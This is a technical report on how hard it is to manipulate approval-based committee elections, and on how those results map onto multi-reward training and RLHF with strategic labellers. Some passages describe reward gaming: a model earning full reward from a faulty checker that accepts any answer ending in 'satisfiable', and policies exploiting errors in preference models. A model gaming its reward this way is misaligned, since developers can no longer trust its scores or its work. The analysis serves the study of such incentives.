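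The impossibility fails for some values of k and n. AV has all three properties when there is one seat, or when there are two seats and an odd number of voters. When n is not a multiple of k, the solver found rules with the required properties for some small elections, but nobody knows whether such rules exist for large ones. Peters settled this question only for a stronger kind of proportionality, which guarantees a seat to any candidate who is the sole choice of more than n/(k + 1) voters. Under that condition, the impossibility holds whenever n ≥ k².

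The theorem covers PAV and SAV, as well as CC if CC's tie-breaking never favours candidates without approvals. SAV qualifies because its scores add up to n, so at most k candidates can reach n/k points, and any candidate who is the sole choice of n/k voters must win. No adjustment that preserves these properties can make any of the three rules strategyproof. MAV is not proportional in this sense, but it can still be manipulated.

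### A coalition that must please every member

Even under AV, voters can gain by acting together, as the four senior jurors did when they agreed on one Mozart and one Beethoven work. Yang studies coalitions that already know which committee w would win and want to replace it. This can happen when an online platform announces a provisional result and lets voters revise their ballots. If v is a manipulator's true ballot, the coalition succeeds if it can cast ballots such that

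|v ∩ w′| > |v ∩ w| for every manipulator v and every winning committee w′.

Every member must get more approved winners than before, however the election breaks ties. This condition is egalitarian because it requires the smallest gain of any member to be at least 1. The jurors' compromise meets it, since each juror goes from no approved winners to one.

A small election shows why the demand can be difficult to meet. Six manipulators each approve a different pair of the four candidates numbered 1 to 4. Four honest voters all approve the same k rival candidates, where k is the number of seats. If everyone votes honestly under AV, each numbered candidate gets three approvals and each rival gets four, so the rivals win every seat and no manipulator approves of any winner.

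With three seats, the coalition can succeed. All six manipulators approve candidates 1, 2 and 3, who then win with six approvals each. Every pair of numbered candidates includes at least one of these three, so every manipulator gains.

With two seats, the coalition has the same voting power and can elect any two numbered candidates in the same way. But every pair of winners leaves out one manipulator. For example, if the coalition elects 1 and 2, the manipulator who approves {3, 4} gets nothing. Each numbered candidate has three supporters in the coalition, so any pair gives the manipulators six approved seats in total, an average of one each. A coalition that has to please every member therefore fails with all six pairs, although a utilitarian coalition would be content with any of them.

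### From the small election to a hardness proof

Yang's proof for AV generalises this example. It starts from Vertex Cover, which asks whether k points of a network can touch every link, and which is NP-hard even if every point has exactly three links. The reduction turns each point into a candidate and each link into a manipulator who approves the two candidates at its ends. It also adds k rivals and four honest voters who approve all the rivals. The example is the case where the network has four points, all linked to one another.

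Each point has three links, so it gets three approvals from honest ballots, one fewer than each rival. If k points touch every link, the manipulators can all approve those points. The k points then win, and every manipulator gets at least one committee member it truly approves of. If no such set exists, no committee of size k satisfies the whole coalition, whatever ballots it casts. A fast method for finding successful manipulations would therefore also solve Vertex Cover quickly.

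In these elections, any committee of k points gives the coalition 3k approved seats in total, so all such committees are equally good for a utilitarian coalition. The difficulty comes entirely from spreading the seats over the members, as in the Set Cover proof for ℓ-Bloc, not from a shortage of votes. A network with 1,000 points has 1,500 links, so 1,500 manipulators face only four honest voters, but they may still struggle to find a committee that suits them all. In many single-winner elections, a coalition this large could elect its favourite.

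The proof for SAV needs more honest voters, because a manipulator who approves k candidates gives each only 1/k of a point. In the four-candidate election with three seats, five honest voters are enough. If everyone votes honestly, each rival gets 5/3 points and each numbered candidate gets 3/2. If all six manipulators instead approve 1, 2 and 3, these candidates get 2 points each and win.

Yang proves the same result for net-satisfaction approval voting (NSAV). Under this rule, the candidates a voter approves gain points as in SAV, and the candidates the voter does not approve lose one point in total, split evenly among them. If an election has enough additional candidates whom nobody approves, each deduction becomes so small that NSAV ranks the other candidates as SAV does.

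MAV requires a different construction, in which the manipulators gain influence by lengthening their ballots. There are again six manipulators and three seats, and a single honest voter approves seven rivals. Each manipulator also has ten extra candidates whom nobody truly approves. If everyone votes honestly, any three rivals form a winning committee, at distance 4 from the honest voter and 5 from each manipulator. Instead, each manipulator approves 1, 2 and 3, plus their own ten extra candidates. The committee {1, 2, 3} is then at distance 10 from every ballot, and every other committee is at distance 12 or more from at least one ballot, so {1, 2, 3} wins. In general, this plan works only if k points touch every link, so manipulation under MAV is NP-hard even with one honest voter.

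These results also hold for coalitions whose members insist on keeping every current winner they approve and adding at least one more. No coalition member in the constructions has an approved winner at the start, so both goals amount to getting at least one.

Yang's paper proves hardness results under PAV and CC for election control, in which an outsider adds or removes voters or candidates, but not for coalitional manipulation. The reduction for AV does not establish that manipulating PAV or CC is at least as hard as manipulating AV, though it may well be.

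### Few candidates or few manipulators

The problem becomes easier if the number of candidates m is small. If a coalition can succeed under AV, it can do so with identical ballots. An algorithm can therefore try every set of at most k candidates as the common ballot, compute the winners and check whether every manipulator has gained. This takes at most 2ᵐ attempts, or about a million for 20 candidates, regardless of the number of voters.

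Under SAV, manipulators sometimes need to cast different ballots to succeed. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one voter approves {a, b}, three approve {d, e, f, g}, and two manipulators want to elect a, b and c. Candidates d to g have 3/4 of a point each. If both manipulators approve {a, b, c}, c gets only 2/3 of a point and loses. If one approves only c and the other approves {a, b}, then a, b and c each get a full point and win. Yang's algorithm for SAV and NSAV therefore considers every possible collection of winning committees and uses an integer program to work out how many manipulators should cast each ballot. It is still fixed-parameter tractable in m, but it is practical only for very small m.

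Yang also gives polynomial-time algorithms for AV, SAV and NSAV when the number of manipulators t is fixed. Like the integer program for ℓ-Bloc, the algorithm for AV groups interchangeable candidates, here by which manipulators approve them. It then only has to choose how many to support from each group, and can focus on those strong enough to win. With m candidates and t manipulators, there are up to 2ᵗ groups and up to about (m + 1)^(2ᵗ) combinations to try. For 100 candidates, that is about 100 million with two manipulators and about 10³² with four.

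Because the exponent depends on t, this is not a fixed-parameter algorithm, unlike the integer program for ℓ-Bloc with utilities of 0 and 1.

| Rule | Coalitional manipulation in Yang's sense | With a fixed number of manipulators | With the number of candidates as parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | NP-hard | Polynomial | FPT |
| SAV and NSAV | NP-hard | Polynomial | FPT |
| MAV | NP-hard | Open | FPT |
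| PAV and CC | No hardness proof | Open | FPT |

### Finding the best ballot when the goal is known

Under ℓ-Bloc, a coalition that has settled on a target committee can quickly find the ballots to elect it. Under SAV, however, Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a group of additional voters can elect a given committee is NP-hard. Each voter's single point is split equally among the candidates they approve, so the group must choose whom and how many to approve so that every target member gets enough points. The problem is easy for one or two voters. It is also easy when the group wants to elect only one particular candidate, because everyone should then approve that candidate alone.

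Aziz and colleagues proved that a single voter cannot compute a utility-maximising ballot under PAV in polynomial time unless P = NP. They state the same result for SAV, but it appears to be wrong if the voter values a committee at the sum of its members' utilities. For a fixed number of approvals j, the SAV voter faces the same problem as a lone manipulator under ℓ-Bloc, except that each approval is worth 1/j of a point instead of 1. That problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which the voter needs to run only once for each possible ballot size.

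### When computing the honest winner is already hard

Under PAV, CC and MAV, part of the difficulty is unrelated to dishonesty. The networks from Yang's reduction also show why. Suppose every point has three links, and the only voters are those who each approve the two ends of a link.

CC counts the voters who approve of at least one winner, so a committee of k points gets the full score only if it touches every link. Under MAV, a voter's distance from the committee is k + 2 if neither end of the voter's link wins and at most k otherwise, so the largest distance is at most k under the same condition. A fast way to compute the winners under either rule would therefore solve Vertex Cover quickly. A coalition that manipulates AV to elect at least one winner each member approves of faces the same problem as computing the winners of a CC election among its members.

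Under PAV, a committee of k points scores 3k, minus 0.5 for every link between two of its members. It reaches 3k only if no two members are linked. Deciding whether a network has k points with no links between them is the NP-hard problem Independent Set. In the four-candidate example, every two candidates are linked, so the best pair scores 5.5 instead of 6. Aziz and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to prove that computing PAV winners is NP-hard, even if each voter approves only two candidates. They also show that the problem is W[1]-hard with the committee size as the parameter.

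This kind of hardness is a poor defence because it burdens the organisers as much as the manipulators. Aziz and colleagues show that deciding whether a given candidate wins under PAV is intractable even without manipulators. Lackner and Skowron point out that NP-hard rules are still usable, since integer-programming software can often compute the winners. An organiser can also fill the seats one at a time, always adding the candidate who raises the PAV score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score.

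In this sequential version of PAV, also called reweighted approval voting, each approval counts for 1/(1 + x), where x is the number of the voter's approved candidates already elected. The order in which candidates win therefore affects who wins later. This rule comes closer to the ideal of being easy to use but hard to manipulate, since its winners are easy to compute but Aziz and colleagues proved that finding a voter's best ballot is NP-hard.

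In one of their examples, a voter wants candidate a to win one of two seats. Eight other voters approve {b, d}, {c, d}, {a, b, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {a, b}, {c} and {a}, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. If the voter approves only a, then b wins the first seat and c the second. If the voter also approves d, then d wins the first seat, which halves the weight of most of the ballots for b and c. The three remaining candidates then tie at 3 points each, and a wins the second seat.

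## What corresponds to voters, candidates and manipulators in reward training

The hardness proofs concern elections in which voters approve candidates for k seats. Training a language model involves no seats or ballots, so the proofs can apply only if parts of training correspond to the parts of an election. The table shows three ways to match them. These mappings, and the calculations below that test the two with reward components as voters, are original analysis and not taken from the literature.

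| | Features as candidates | Responses as candidates | People as voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Reward components | Reward components | Labellers, or firms that supply reward models |
| Candidates | Features a response can include | Complete responses | Policies that training could produce |
| Winner | A response with at most k features | One response | The trained policy |
| False ballots | None | None | Misreported preferences |
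| Possible source of hardness | Satisfying every component with k features | The number of possible responses | Finding a lie that benefits several parties |

### A response as a committee of features

Suppose a customer-service model can put at most two elements in a reply. Five reward components score the reply for tone, empathy, relevance, accuracy and sourcing, and each gives one point for every element it approves:

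- an apology that restates the problem (tone, empathy, relevance);
- a thank-you that names the product (tone, empathy, relevance);
- refund instructions with a link to the policy (accuracy, sourcing).

If training maximises the sum, the highest-scoring reply consists of the apology and the thank-you. It gets 6 points but doesn't tell the customer how to get a refund. Replacing the thank-you with the instructions lowers the sum to 5 but gives every component a point, so the more useful reply has the higher minimum.

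Let Aᵢ be the set of features that component i approves and S the set of features in the response. If scores add up over features, component i gives |Aᵢ ∩ S| points. The sum over all components is the total number of approvals that the features in S receive, so the k most-approved features maximise it. Getting at least one point from every component is Set Cover, the problem used in the hardness proof for egalitarian coalitions. As with coalitions of voters, the sum is therefore easy to maximise and the minimum is hard to maximise.

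But it does not reproduce manipulation. The model writes the reply directly, so it has no need to influence an election. Its task is the one an egalitarian coalition faces when ties are broken in the coalition's favour. That task is equally hard for a model that does exactly what the designers want, so the hardness hinders honest work as much as gaming, as it does under PAV and CC. A model can also improve its minimum score without finding the best possible response.

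The contrast also depends on scores adding up over features. Many components are pass/fail, such as a check that a program runs. If each component gives at most one point, however many approved features the response contains, the sum becomes the CC score. This sum reaches its maximum possible value only when every component is satisfied, so getting full marks is as hard under the sum as under the minimum.

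The sum is also hard to maximize when features count only in combination. Suppose each component gives a point only if the response contains both features of a particular pair. If the features are nodes in a network and the components are the links between them, k features earn k(k − 1)/2 points only if all of them are linked to one another. Finding such a group is the clique problem, the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem.

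Even with additive scores, Set Cover is easy when there are few components. An algorithm can go through the features one by one and record the fewest needed to satisfy each combination of components. With K components and m features, this takes roughly 2ᴷ · m steps, which is 32,000 for 5 components and 1,000 features but about 10¹⁵ for 40 components and the same number of features. Any hardness would therefore require a reward with many components, such as a long checklist, rather than two or three.

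### One winning response

Committee elections are hard because candidates can form so many combinations. Treating each complete response as a candidate for a single seat may seem more natural, but it removes this difficulty. Choosing the best response from a list is trivial. With 64 sampled responses and five components, a program computes 320 scores, combines the five for each response by sum or minimum, and keeps the response with the highest result.

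A language model, however, chooses from a very large set of possible outputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, define this set as all sequences of tokens up to a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

Maximising even a single reward over such a set can be NP-hard. Suppose the prompt contains a satisfiability problem, and the reward is 1 if the response solves it and 0 otherwise. Checking a response is easy, but any fast way to find one that earns the reward would also solve satisfiability quickly. This hardness cannot come from combining rewards, because there is only one.

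A developer could also give each clause its own reward component. Each component would be easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying all of them at once would be hard. The sum and the minimum of the components both reach their highest possible value only when every clause contains a true term, so neither makes full reward easier to achieve. The contrast between utilitarian and egalitarian coalitions disappears here because the hardness comes from the task itself.

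Gaming the reward can avoid that hardness. If a faulty checker accepts any response that ends with the word "satisfiable", a model can earn the reward without solving the problem.

### Labellers who misreport their preferences

When the voters are people, they can cast false ballots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then use it to train the language model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this process can implicitly combine preferences as Borda voting does, which gives labellers a reason to misreport theirs. Borda is one of the rules under which a lone manipulator can quickly find a successful ballot.

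Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem with N labellers. Each labeller assigns a weight to each of d known features, and their utility from a response is the weighted sum of its features. Each labeller compares n fixed pairs of responses and chooses with some randomness. A strategic labeller chooses as if they had different weights.

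An RLHF method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise their own expected utility in this way, whatever data the others provide. It is ε-strategyproof if the gain is never more than ε. Both definitions apply to one labeller at a time, so they don't cover coalitions.

One of their examples involves two labellers, here called Ana and Ben, and two responses with two features each. Response a has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and b has (3/4, 0). Ana cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, the total utility is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a method that maximises the sum chooses a. If Ana instead pretends to dislike the second feature, giving it a weight of −1, the total for a falls to 1/2 and b wins. Ana's true utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

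The same lie works against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller. Suppose Ben gives each feature a weight of 1/2. Response a is then worth 1/2 to each labeller, while b is worth 3/4 to Ana and 3/8 to Ben, so a wins if both are honest. After Ana's lie, a appears to be worth nothing to her, and b wins. If the policy can mix the two responses, it chooses b with probability 4/7, and Ana is still better off than if she had been honest. Replacing the sum with a minimum therefore does not prevent the lie or make it harder to find.

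A single dishonest labeller can do much more damage. In another example, all labellers except one care about the first of three features, and the remaining labeller cares only about the second. Response a has a lot of the first feature. Response b has a tiny amount of the second and a lot of the third, which nobody values. The remaining labeller makes b win by pretending to care strongly about the third feature, and gains almost nothing while the others lose nearly all their utility.

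### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with N labellers achieves at most 1/N of the best possible total utility in the worst case. If the best policy has an average utility of about 1, the loss in average utility is then at least (N − 1)/N.

The proof turns voting problems into RLHF problems and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem implies that, on these problems, a strategyproof method must always follow the same labeller, always choose between the same two responses, or pick at random among such methods. Following one labeller can produce a much lower total value than another choice would. Suppose that labeller values response a at 1 and b at slightly less, while the other N − 1 labellers value b at almost 1 and a at almost 0. The method chooses a, for a total of about 1, although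 b would give almost N.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids this loss in a restricted setting:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight of each feature across the labellers.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. Suppose three labellers give a feature weights of 2, −1 and −3. The average is negative, but the first labeller can make it positive by claiming a weight of 20, while the median stays at −1.

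Under this method, labellers would never gain from lying if they could report their weights directly. But the method has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The largest possible gain is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and κ measures how poorly a labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves this bound.

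The guarantee requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This means the achievable feature averages must form a hyperrectangle, which is a rectangle generalized to any number of dimensions. The example with Ana and Ben violates this condition because more of the first feature means less of the second, as with detail and brevity.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the method's policy approaches the best one as the number of labellers grows, if each provides enough comparisons. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 2, the average is 0.2, but the median stays at −1 however many labellers there are. The method then minimises a feature that would increase total utility.

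### Voting on each comparison

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine preferences once people have reported them, leaving out the problem of estimating them. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features. In a family of methods it calls voting by issues, each participant votes for one of two responses to a query, and additional votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it. All these methods are strategyproof, because participants can only choose a side and cannot exaggerate how much they care.

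Standard RLHF, which pools comparisons without recording who made them, comes close to this family under some conditions. If labellers always choose the response they prefer and the training queries are representative of later use, the fitted model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as one that answers each query by following a randomly chosen labeller. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF is strategyproof in this limit.

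This does not contradict the example with Ana and Ben. The methods in that example estimate each labeller's weights, which the labeller can exaggerate, and then choose the response with the highest combined score. The RLHF result applies to a model that reproduces the labellers' choices in proportion, not one that always chooses the response with the highest fitted reward.

Following a random participant gives strong preferences no more weight than weak ones, which can lower total utility. If nine people each gain 0.1 from an answer and a tenth loses 1, the answer lowers total utility, but the model still gives it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss is unbounded in the worst case. It was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food distribution, moral dilemmas and the preferences of 2,387 people about language-model responses.

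### Firms that supply reward models

Sun and colleagues consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that jointly pay to fine-tune one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. For example, a group that assigns some positive value to every response can understate the value of its least favourite one.

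The test used Llama-2 7B, with one reward model for harmlessness and another for humour. To save computation, the winner was chosen from a finite list of models made by blending separately trained ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's reward from its own.

Payments removed the advantage by charging each group for the welfare that the other groups lose because it participates. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Computing the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group. The method works only with an objective that adds up rewards, so it does not extend to maximising the minimum reward.

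Payments and influence can also reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models crowd workers who may lie about their preferences to gain influence or money. In this setting, a method is truthful if workers end up with more long-term influence or pay by reporting honestly than by misreporting.

This research identifies real manipulators, but it is about whether lying benefits them, not how hard it is to find a good lie. In the examples, they only have to exaggerate, which requires no elaborate search. The committee results would apply directly to a different procedure, in which a developer let firms approve principles for a model's behaviour and trained the model on the k principles with the most approvals. This would be an AV election, and Yang's hardness result would cover coalitions in which every firm insists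 on gaining from the manipulation.

### Reward functions that learn to vote

A fixed reward component, such as a length score, cannot vote strategically because it has no preferences about the final policy and assigns the same number to the same response every time. It could do so only if developers gave it a separate learner that voted on its behalf.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories, each represented by its own reward function. In their method, Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory receives a budget of votes to spend for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by its confidence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

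The tests of the method used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit X people.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |

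Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large, but the learners almost never settled on it. Each spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the favourite of the theory with slightly more weight won. When each learner trained without knowing which theory it would face, the system sometimes chose the compromise. Knowing the other voters thus helped the learners vote tactically. However, the learners had only three actions to vote on, so they faced none of the combinatorial difficulty of a committee election.

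Ecoffet and Lehman also tried variance voting, which calculates the votes directly from each theory's expected rewards and rescales them to have the same variance. This prevents tactical voting, and the system often chooses the compromise.

Another weakness of variance voting is that adding an option ranked last under every theory can change the result. Suppose the agent can divert the trolley towards one person, for a reward of −1 under both theories, or do nothing, for −10 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. With 60% of the weight on the utilitarian theory, the agent diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" action with rewards of −300 and −10. In a one-step calculation with these numbers, the gap between diverting and doing nothing shrinks from 2 standard deviations under both theories to 0.06 under the utilitarian theory and 0.22 under the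 deontological one. After weighting, the deontological gap in favour of doing nothing (0.09) is larger than the utilitarian gap in favour of diverting (0.04), so the agent does nothing.

### A policy that writes the candidates

In ordinary reward training, the policy is the part that adapts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design as mechanism design with a single agent, so a reward that the agent games is a mechanism that is not incentive compatible. This is a helpful way to think about incentives, but the policy differs from a dishonest voter because it has no ballot to falsify and instead produces the responses that the reward components score.

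The candidate responses a model generates can also affect a reward model that developers are still fitting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a set of generated responses may contain many near-copies of the same answer, which can change the learned reward. For example, if three voters in a Borda election prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. If B′ is added, a slightly worse copy of B that every voter ranks just below it, A gets 6 points and B gets 7. B now wins, although no voter's preference between A and B has changed.

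Adding a candidate to change the result is a form of election control. AV is immune to it, as Yang notes, because a new candidate does not change the others' scores and so cannot help a losing candidate win. Under SAV, a new candidate can take part of a voter's point from a rival, and finding the right candidates to add is NP-hard even with a single seat.

AV's immunity would not stop a policy from gaming a reward, because a response the policy adds can itself win. Additional responses can also matter in GRPO, because they change the group's average. In a group with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the second response is below the average of 0.75, so training makes it less likely. If two more responses get 0, the average falls to 0.375, and training makes the 0.5 response more likely.

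### Bribed graders and honest ones

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that optimisation can systematically favour responses that a preference model overrates, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging them out. This resembles bribery more than manipulation. In election theory, a briber pays voters to change their votes in favour of a particular candidate. Similarly, the policy gets some of the graders to score its response higher.

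*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI leaderboards, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. A developer who trains a model on a dataset's test data raises the model in that dataset's ranking, which is like paying a voter to move a candidate up. Finding the cheapest set of voters to pay so that the model comes first is NP-hard if the leaderboard uses the Borda count or the mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset.

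If the leaderboard uses average scores and every dataset takes the same resources to train on, the problem is easy. The developer trains on the datasets with the largest possible gains until the model reaches the top. The same approach would work for a summed reward if a policy could exploit each component separately and with the same resources.

Gordienko and colleagues found exact solutions even for the mean win rate, using integer programming on two real benchmarks. They assumed that training on a dataset leads to a perfect score.

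| | Datasets | Models | Needed under average score | Needed under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 22 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 4,507 | 13 | 22 |

The last two columns show the median number of datasets that a developer would need to train on. The mean win rate offers more protection on both benchmarks because the developer has to corrupt more datasets. Ordinary software can find those datasets, so the difficulty of finding them adds little protection.

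Training can also go wrong when every grader is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, study someone who decides which people judge which items but cannot change their judgments. Suppose Alice is stricter than Bob about health advice, and Bob is stricter than Alice about political content. Assigning Alice the health advice and Bob the political content makes a model trained on their judgments more likely to label responses unsafe, even though neither person's workload changes.

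In an experiment on chatbot safety, 104 people each judged three responses. The researchers used people's past judgments to choose who judged which responses, aiming to get more "unsafe" ratings. In one split of the data, the trained model labelled 72% of new responses unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgments. In another split, the figures were 5% and 0%. In a larger design, the direction of the effect depended on which neutral assignments the researchers used for comparison.

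Good assignments are easy to find. Given a prediction of how each person would judge each item, choosing the assignments with the highest total is a network-flow problem that fast algorithms can solve. Liu and colleagues found that limiting the choices was a more effective safeguard. In a second experiment, people rated hazards in road videos, and the researchers trained one model to give high ratings and another to give low ones. The average gap between the two was 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. It fell to 2.8 when a rule that ignored people's judgments fixed half of the assignments in advance.

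## What changes when the learner can randomise

The hardness proofs for egalitarian coalitions concern whether one fixed committee can satisfy every coalition member. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, so it can alternate between outputs that fail on different reward components. Whether egalitarian hardness carries over to training therefore depends on whether the designers take the minimum over components before or after averaging over outputs. The calculations below on lotteries over committees are original to this report.

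### Drawing the committee by lot

In the election with four numbered candidates, two seats and one manipulator approving each pair of candidates, every fixed committee leaves one manipulator with no approved winner. If the coalition instead elects one of the six pairs at random, each candidate wins with probability 1/2, so each manipulator gets one approved winner on average. The manipulator who approves {3, 4} gets none only if the draw produces {1, 2}, and the same is true of the others with their opposite pairs, so each has at least one approved winner with probability 5/6.

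No lottery improves on either figure. Every pair gives the six manipulators six approved seats in total, so they cannot all average more than one seat. Every pair also leaves out exactly one manipulator, so the six probabilities of being left out add up to 1, and at least one must be 1/6 or more.

| Plan | Worst-off member's average number of approved winners | Worst-off member's chance of at least one | Lowest number in each committee, averaged over draws |
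|---|---|---|---|
| Always {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} or {3, 4}, equally likely | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All six pairs, equally likely | 1 | 5/6 | 0 |

A linear program finds the best lottery for the worst-off member's average. Let p_c be the probability that candidate c wins a seat, and let u(c) again be the utility that manipulator u assigns to c:

maximise s subject to

- 0 ≤ p_c ≤ 1 for every candidate c,
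- Σ_c p_c = k,
- Σ_c p_c · u(c) ≥ s for every manipulator u.

This is essentially the integer program for ℓ-Bloc without the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. That requirement made the problem hard. Dropping it leaves a linear program, and fast algorithms exist for linear programs of any size. In the example, one solution sets every p_c to 1/2.

A fractional solution gives each candidate c a separate probability p_c of winning, but an election needs exactly k winners. The organiser can choose them by laying the candidates end to end on a line of length k, giving each a segment of length p_c. The organiser then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and marks it, along with the points 1, 2, …, k − 1 further along. The candidates whose segments contain a mark win. No segment is longer than 1, so no candidate gets two marks, and each gets one with probability p_c. For example,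 if a, b and c should win two seats with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the procedure elects {a, b} with probability 0.4, {a, c} with probability 0.1 and {b, c} with probability 0.5.

The networks in Yang's proof for AV show how much easier randomising makes the problem. Each of the m points has three links, and each link is a manipulator who approves the two points it joins. If every point wins one of the k seats with probability k/m, every manipulator gets 2k/m approved winners on average. No lottery can guarantee every manipulator more, because 2k/m is also the average over the whole coalition. With 1,000 points and 600 seats, each manipulator expects 1.2 approved winners. Deciding whether one fixed set of 600 points touches every link can be far more difficult, since Vertex Cover is NP-hard on these networks.

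The same change makes egalitarian manipulation easy in every ℓ-Bloc election with a fixed tie-breaking order. Suppose the manipulators receive weights that add up to 1, and the coalition maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. The least favourable weights are those that make this maximum as small as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the maximum under those weights equals the average utility that the best lottery guarantees to the worst-off member. In the four-candidate election, equal weights limit the sum to 1. For any given weights, the coalition has a utilitarian goal, so the algorithm of Bredereck and colleagues finds its best committee and the ballots to elect it. Standard optimisation methods can find the least favourable weights and a matching lottery by running that algorithm a polynomial number of times.

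Randomising works here because getting two approved winners in one draw makes up for a manipulator getting none in another. This stops working if a second approved winner adds nothing to the manipulator's score. A lottery can then give every manipulator a full point on average only if every committee it might draw gives every manipulator an approved winner, so finding such a lottery is as hard as finding such a committee. Pass/fail reward components also give no extra credit beyond a pass, so a policy can get full marks on average only if every response it might produce passes every check.

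### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and let Rᵢ(y) be the score from component i. The two ways of using a minimum are

- minimum of averages: minᵢ Σ_y π(y) Rᵢ(y);
- minimum per response: Σ_y π(y) minᵢ Rᵢ(y).

In the minimum of averages, each component's average is linear in the probabilities π(y). The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the corresponding average of their scores. If the responses and their scores are listed, a linear program finds the best policy.

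When the minimum is taken per response, a mixture's score is the average of minᵢ Rᵢ(y) over its responses. An average never exceeds its largest term, so some individual response scores at least as high as any mixture. When responses are sets of k features, finding one that gets a point from every component is still Set Cover, and randomising does not make it easier.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Flipping a coin between the first two actions earns an average of 1.5 on each reward, which maximises the lower of the two averages. If the score is instead based on the lower reward of each action, the coin flip earns 0 and the third action is best, with 1.

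Randomising does not always raise the minimum of averages. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which one action reaches the first of two goals with probability 0.6, another reaches the second with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. The best mixture of the first two actions reaches each goal with probability only about 0.34, so the third action alone is the best choice.

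In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the minimum of averages is a special case of the scalarised expected return, and the minimum per response is a special case of the expected scalarised return. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) recommends the scalarised expected return when average performance over many runs matters and the expected scalarised return when each run matters.

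*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third possibility, applying the minimum, or another such function, to the rewards at each step and then summing the results. Suppose a task has two steps with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum at each step is 0, so they sum to 0, but the total rewards are (1, 1), whose minimum is 1. A developer who scores the intermediate steps of a long task therefore has to decide whether a good step can make up for a bad one, even within a single response.

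### Which training methods use which minimum

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the minimum of averages to train language models on feedback from groups with different preferences. Their method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds:

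1. Estimate the average reward that each group's reward model gives to the current policy.
2. Select the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The minimum of several linear functions is concave, and repeatedly raising whichever function is lowest is a standard way to maximise it. The guarantee applies when the method can adjust each response's probability freely, which is not true of a neural network. The method also needs good estimates for each group, and Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority.

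Another way to maximise the minimum of averages is to search over weighted sums of the rewards. For each choice of weights, an optimal policy achieves the largest possible average weighted sum. Park and colleagues prove that the lowest value of this optimum, across all choices of weights, equals the best achievable minimum average. This lowest value is easy to search for because the optimum is a convex function of the weights. *MPO* (2025) describes the same link between MaxMin-RLHF and training on weighted sums.

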